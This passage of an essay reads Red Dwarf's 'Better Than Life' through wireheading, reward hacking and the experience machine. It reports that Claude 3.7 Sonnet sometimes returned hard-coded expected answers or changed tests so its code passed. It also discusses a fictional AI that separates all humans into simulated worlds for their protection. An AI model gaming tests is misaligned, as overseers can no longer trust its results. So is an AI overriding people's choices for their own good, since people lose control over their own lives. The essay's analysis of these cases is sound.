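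For Lister, the paperclips are a real life with people he loves, and the counter is how much of that life he seems to have. Unlike the agent, he has very little to lose before he enters the game. Kochanski is dead, there is no town, and he has almost none of that life on the ship. Since he would have almost none of it whether or not he played, even someone who cared mostly about the real thing might choose by how much he would seem to have. But Lister does have his health, a few companions and some hope of getting back to Earth, and if he counts those he should refuse. The novels don't show him making this choice.

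Once Lister has forgotten entering the game, he is like a paperclip-making agent whose counter somebody else has set to an enormous number, and who believes the paperclips exist. He is mistaken about the facts, but he is still trying to be a good husband and father, and he would presumably be horrified to learn that his family wasn't real. An agent in this position isn't wireheading, at least not by choice.

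Lister learns of his mistake from the messages on his arm. He now knows that the first column is zero, but he goes up the drive anyway. From then until Rimmer wrecks the town, he is wireheading in the AI sense, or as close to it as the story gets. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the agent can look at both columns at once, while Lister seems to get through the evening by not looking at the first.

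Wireheading is an extreme case of reward hacking, a much more common problem in which an agent scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to track. If the agent made 200 paperclips too flimsy to hold paper, it would be reward hacking, even though the counter was working perfectly. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a real example. The model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the particular answers the tests expected instead of writing code that solved the general problem. Sometimes it changed the tests to match its code. Changing the tests comes closer to wireheading because it interferes with the measure itself, although the model still hadn't taken over the signal that trained it.

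In the 1988 episode, Rimmer learns from a letter that he has passed his astronavigation exam. This is more like a changed test, because his result improves without any improvement in his navigation.

### The players as the counter

So far the player has been the agent, but the game can also be the agent, acting on the players. Suppose its designers had built it to maximise the satisfaction it detects in players' brains. It could raise the reading from Lister's brain by giving him a family that he only seems to have, and his wasting muscles wouldn't lower that reading as long as he didn't feel them. None of this requires the game to be hostile to him or to malfunction.

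The wireheading reading explains the starvation better than the first reading does, but it is harder to reconcile with what happens to Rimmer. A machine that was good at maximising satisfaction would repair his self-loathing or ignore it, but "Better Than Life" gives him seven children, a mortgage and a tarantula. The game seems to carry out whatever it finds in a player's mind without checking whether the player is pleased, so it isn't a competent version of the machine that people worry about.

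In February 2010, a pseudonymous writer posted to an internet forum a satirical story about a more competent machine than Better Than Life. The story is a memo to the head of the Omega Corporation from Gamma, his vice president for "Hedonic Maximization". The company sells a Much-Better-Life Simulator, which works out the most enjoyable life a customer could have, puts him in it, and erases his memory of going in. Gamma can't understand why sales are so poor. People refuse even a free trial, some of them because they say they would never want to come back.

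Gamma thinks this is absurd, but the paperclip agent would understand it. The agent would refuse a change that made it care only about its counter, because it would judge the change by what it cares about now, which is paperclips. Knowing that it would be delighted afterwards wouldn't persuade it, whereas Gamma judges everything from the point of view of the person afterwards. An early version of the simulator had an off switch, which focus groups quite liked, but the company removed it on the grounds that nobody could reasonably want to interrupt a perfect life. Gamma now proposes to install the device by force in every customer who can afford it and bill their accounts, since they will forget the coercion at once and be much happier. The memo ends with Gamma worrying that "there's something we're just not getting."

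The novels' game also hides the moment of entry, but players can still leave. This makes it much less frightening than Omega's product, even though leaving is hard. It also matters who installs the device. Hamilton worries about this in the case of Jennison, who seems to have died an addict's death but may have been murdered. Yudkowsky, who would object to the holodeck anyway, separately objects to any "external puppet master" who arranges people's lives without their knowledge, even if the lives go well. By that standard, Lister has a complaint against the game while he doesn't know about it, but a weaker one once he knows and stays.

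Omega wants to sell something, but the AI in Deni Ellis Béchard's novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* does the same kind of thing out of concern for people's safety. Every human being wakes up alone in a room, and the AI tells them that it has separated them from each other forever, for their own protection. It then gives each of them a reality based on their desires. When Béchard described this to a friend, the friend asked, "Where do I sign up?" Béchard explains the idea in *What If Instead of Making Paperclips ...*, an essay for Literary Hub. He had been reading about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips because somebody asked it to make them. He thought an AI was far more likely to follow good instructions too rigidly. People are the greatest danger to other people, so a machine that must protect everybody has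 a reason to keep them all apart, and simulated worlds make up for the loss.

Lister might well have asked the same thing. But the separate rooms would matter to him, because players of "Better Than Life" can enter each other's fantasies. Lister leaves because Rimmer drives into Bedford Falls and destroys it. Béchard's AI protects people from others like Rimmer, so it would have kept him out.

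## Whether the story supports the lesson drawn from it

Grant and Naylor made the game in "Better Than Life" lethal, which muddles the story's obvious lesson that nobody should choose a pleasant illusion over real life. A synopsis of the second novel on Worlds Without End, an online catalogue of science fiction, ends with the words "The only catch is that the game kills." If that is the only catch, somebody who refuses to play may just want to stay alive, and may still find the illusion appealing.

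### If the game didn't kill

Bostrom (2024) asks in *Deep Utopia* what people would do with their lives if advanced AI went well and nobody needed to work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he assumes people could then wirehead safely, so the worst fate for someone with nothing to do would be to live in bliss forever. He thinks wireheading disgusts us because its nearest equivalents, such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry. A better version could combine the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity, then offer a different mixture in the afternoon. If that seemed meaningless, the technology could supply a feeling of meaning too.

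Even with the body safe, some people would still consider this cheating, because those who did it would feel happy and sure that their lives had meaning, and they would be wrong. Bostrom suggests occupations to satisfy increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to wireheading could appreciate art or drink tea, and the 162,330th cup may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Someone who wants a chance of failure could climb Everest on foot, although a machine could put him on the summit. Someone who needs to make a difference to another person could climb Everest because that person has pledged to be sad otherwise. Astral Codex Ten finds this last idea "a little gimmicky".

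Rimmer and Kryten can't starve, so in the novels the game is already physically safe for them. In the passage New Escapologist quotes, Kryten means to wash only a few of the cafeteria's dishes and is still washing eight months later. The work is much like the Everest pledge. The cafeteria is deserted, so nobody will eat off the plates, and they are dirty only so that Kryten can clean them. It seems to waste his time even though it does him no physical harm.

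Still, Kryten had come to rescue his friends, and they were starving while he washed dishes. Perhaps the eight months seem wasted only because his friends were waiting for him, and nobody would be waiting in Bostrom's world. He leaves the cafeteria ashamed, but partly because mechanoids aren't supposed to have desires, which has nothing to do with whether the dishes are real. Removing death from the story therefore weakens the lesson, but the suspicion of cheating remains.

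### Whether Rimmer is to blame

In the episode, the fantasy goes wrong long before anybody could starve. A fair amount supports the University of Edinburgh post's view that only Rimmer is at fault. Lister gets his caviar vindaloo, the Cat goes out with a mermaid who is a fish from the waist up, and both are perfectly happy until Rimmer turns up with his seven children. Everybody blames him afterwards, and he apologises.

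But one could also blame the game, because a device that searches minds for desires will find fear and self-loathing as well. In Smith's transcript, Rimmer complains that his brain "just keeps fantasising horribleness", and says he put the tarantula, his greatest fear, up his own trouser leg. The game seems unable to distinguish what a player wants from what he can't stop thinking about. The newsreader describes a crowd of disappointed customers so large that it took rubber nuclear weapons to disperse them. In a product with such a large market, this would be a serious fault, since presumably some of those customers had fears too.

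The scene with Rimmer's father also counts against blaming Rimmer for everything. Rimmer longs for his father's praise, but his father insults him instead because the Cat finds that funnier. The cruelty is small, but it comes from a contented player with no self-loathing, whose wish the game grants at Rimmer's expense.

Fantasy Book Review's stranger explanation of the novels is that the game fulfils Rimmer's deepest fantasies by tormenting him, because he hates himself. If so, the game is working as advertised, since he wants to be punished. A Goodreads reviewer notices an early sign of this in the first novel, where Rimmer's supermodel wife is having an affair with the pool cleaner.

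Rimmer might want bad things to happen, or fear them, or just expect them. "Nice things just don't happen to me," he says, which sounds like an expectation. A machine that built a world out of any of these would produce much the same mortgage and tarantula, but it would be giving him what he wanted only in the first case. Even then, he wouldn't necessarily be better off. In the episode he grabs Lister and begs for help, and in the second novel he runs for the exit. Philosophers who think a good life consists of getting what one wants often count only the desires a person would have if he were well informed and thinking clearly. Rimmer's wish to suffer, if he has one, probably wouldn't qualify.

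Overall, the case for blaming the game is stronger than the case for blaming Rimmer, because Kryten spends eight months at a sink and Lister turns back from an exit, though neither hates himself. In the episode, however, the case against Rimmer is reasonable, because the others do no harm beyond one rude remark and a stolen cigar.

### What a made-up story can show

Grant and Naylor had reasons to make the game go wrong, since three contented men playing golf for half an hour wouldn't make much of a sitcom. One commenter at Ganymede & Titan has always wondered whether they wrote the escape for the first novel and held it back to give that book a cliffhanger. Either way, the cliffhanger depends on Lister walking back up the drive, so his return isn't evidence of what a real person would do.

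Skeptic's Play's blog post *Argument from fiction* (2007) objects to this sort of reasoning in general. A writer who wants to teach a lesson can have a character obey or disobey it, then reward or punish the character accordingly. On this view, Lister and the Cat starve because Grant and Naylor decided that they should. The story doesn't teach its lesson very neatly, though, since nobody escapes by learning to prefer reality, and the man who saves everyone does so because he can't enjoy himself.

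Yudkowsky (2007) reports in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated these stories as something like history, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, even though they didn't believe the stories were true. But a storyteller has to entertain, and even the most careful one must choose a single course of events, while a forecast can assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a parody of a story written like a forecast, in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent.

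He also thinks stories make people skip most of the work of forecasting. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one possibility from 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one possibility without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering. Those 98 bits would narrow the field to four possibilities, and choosing among the four would take only two more bits.

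A forecast based on the novels would have the same problem. It would require a device that reads desires, erases the memory of starting, leaves its users unfed, kills anyone whose friends unplug him, and has an exit that works only for people who want it. If each of these features independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all five would be one in 32. The story also draws attention to whether players will escape in time. Somebody worried about immersive games might do better to ask about a game that people can leave whenever they like but play for six hours every evening.

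A parable can still clarify a distinction. Readers can use Rimmer to see the difference between granting what a mind produces and benefiting the person, whether or not a machine like the game is possible. Nozick's tank likewise isn't evidence that anyone will build one. Yudkowsky himself used the holodeck in the same year to work out what he valued, without predicting that anybody would own one. Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* calls for more fiction of this kind. It criticises Bostrom for including several stories but setting none in utopia, and suggests that a fair test of his vision is whether anyone can write about people there whose lives we would recognise as happy and meaningful.

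Grant and Naylor's choice of details affects what a reader concludes. Lister's wasted muscles make leaving the game look wise, but the empty ship makes it look bleak. Changing the details one at a time shows how much each one affects that conclusion.

### Four altered versions

Suppose the game fed its players. The ship could evidently have done so, since a Ganymede & Titan commenter mentions that Lister and the Cat later rip themselves off their drips. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay arguing that people want more than pleasure, describes a machine that gives its user maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life. Its builders then launch it into deep space so that nobody can interfere. According to the essay, most people still say no. This finding is informal, but it suggests that people don't refuse only because they fear an early death.

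Once the body is safe, the objection to playing depends on what else the player gives up. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog lists what Nozick's machine lacks, including true personal relationships, achievements, genuine autonomy and deep understanding. A well-fed Lister would keep some autonomy and his relationship with Rimmer, but his marriage would still be false. He would also depend on somebody outside to keep the ship safe. By the time the crew leave the game in the second novel, Holly has shut himself down and a planet is about three weeks from hitting them, and feeding the players through a drip would not prevent that. The objection is therefore weaker but still holds. This version also supports blaming the game, because food wouldn't have helped Rimmer, who is miserable without ever going hungry, and a living player with his problems would suffer for longer if the game fed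 him.

If players kept their memories, they could agree to what was happening to them. They do keep them in the episode, and there is almost no objection to playing that version for an afternoon. A permanent stay is more doubtful, because Lister would be living with a family he knew to be false. Another Ganymede & Titan commenter suggests that once Lister knows, Bedford Falls becomes less like the film so that he can ignore where he is. Astral Codex Ten describes a use for forgetting, in which someone bored with utopia spends a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of any other life. His struggles would feel serious because he wouldn't know he could call for help. A player could agree to that in advance, but nobody in the novels remembers agreeing to anything.

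The best support for those who blame Rimmer is that the players keep their memories. Lister and the Cat know they are in a game and enjoy it until he spoils it. Rimmer also knows that the tarantula in his boxer shorts is imaginary, but knowing this doesn't help him get rid of it.

If players had been able to leave alone, Rimmer would have passed through his archway at the first attempt instead of bouncing back. But then he wouldn't have driven into Bedford Falls, and Lister and the Cat might well have starved. Lister already had an exit in front of him on Christmas Eve and didn't take it, so a working exit is not enough to free a player who would rather stay.

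An Astral Codex Ten review discusses a similar problem in places where people suspend utopia so that climbing a mountain carries a real risk of death. A climber who falls into a crevasse may shout that he regrets his choice and wants to be rescued. The review suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, and raises the question of whether the law should allow zones without one. A safe word suits Rimmer, who wants to get out, but Lister would need to arrange in advance for the game to end on a set date, even if he begged for one more night. Otherwise, the objection to playing still applies to him. Letting Rimmer leave alone would end his torment without curing his self-loathing, which supports blaming the game. His mind makes the fantasy unpleasant, but if he is right about the rule, the game's design keeps him in it.

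Without Rimmer, Lister and the Cat would carry on with their golf in the episode, and there would be little reason not to join them. In the novels, they would probably die happy without him. WhatCulture describes much the same outcomes, with players wasting away if all goes well and suffering if someone like Rimmer is with them. The episode therefore supports blaming Rimmer, while the novels support blaming the game. Even in his absence, another player's state of mind could spoil the game. In the first novel, Lister nearly drinks himself to death after learning that he is the last human being alive. If he had put on the headset that week, his fantasy might have been less pleasant than Bedford Falls.

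The hardest case combines two of the changes. If Lister were fed by a drip and Rimmer never came to town, Lister could grow old in Bedford Falls. Starvation and sabotage would no longer be reasons to leave, but his wife and sons would still not be real. Grant and Naylor never wrote that version, so they never had to decide whether he should stay.
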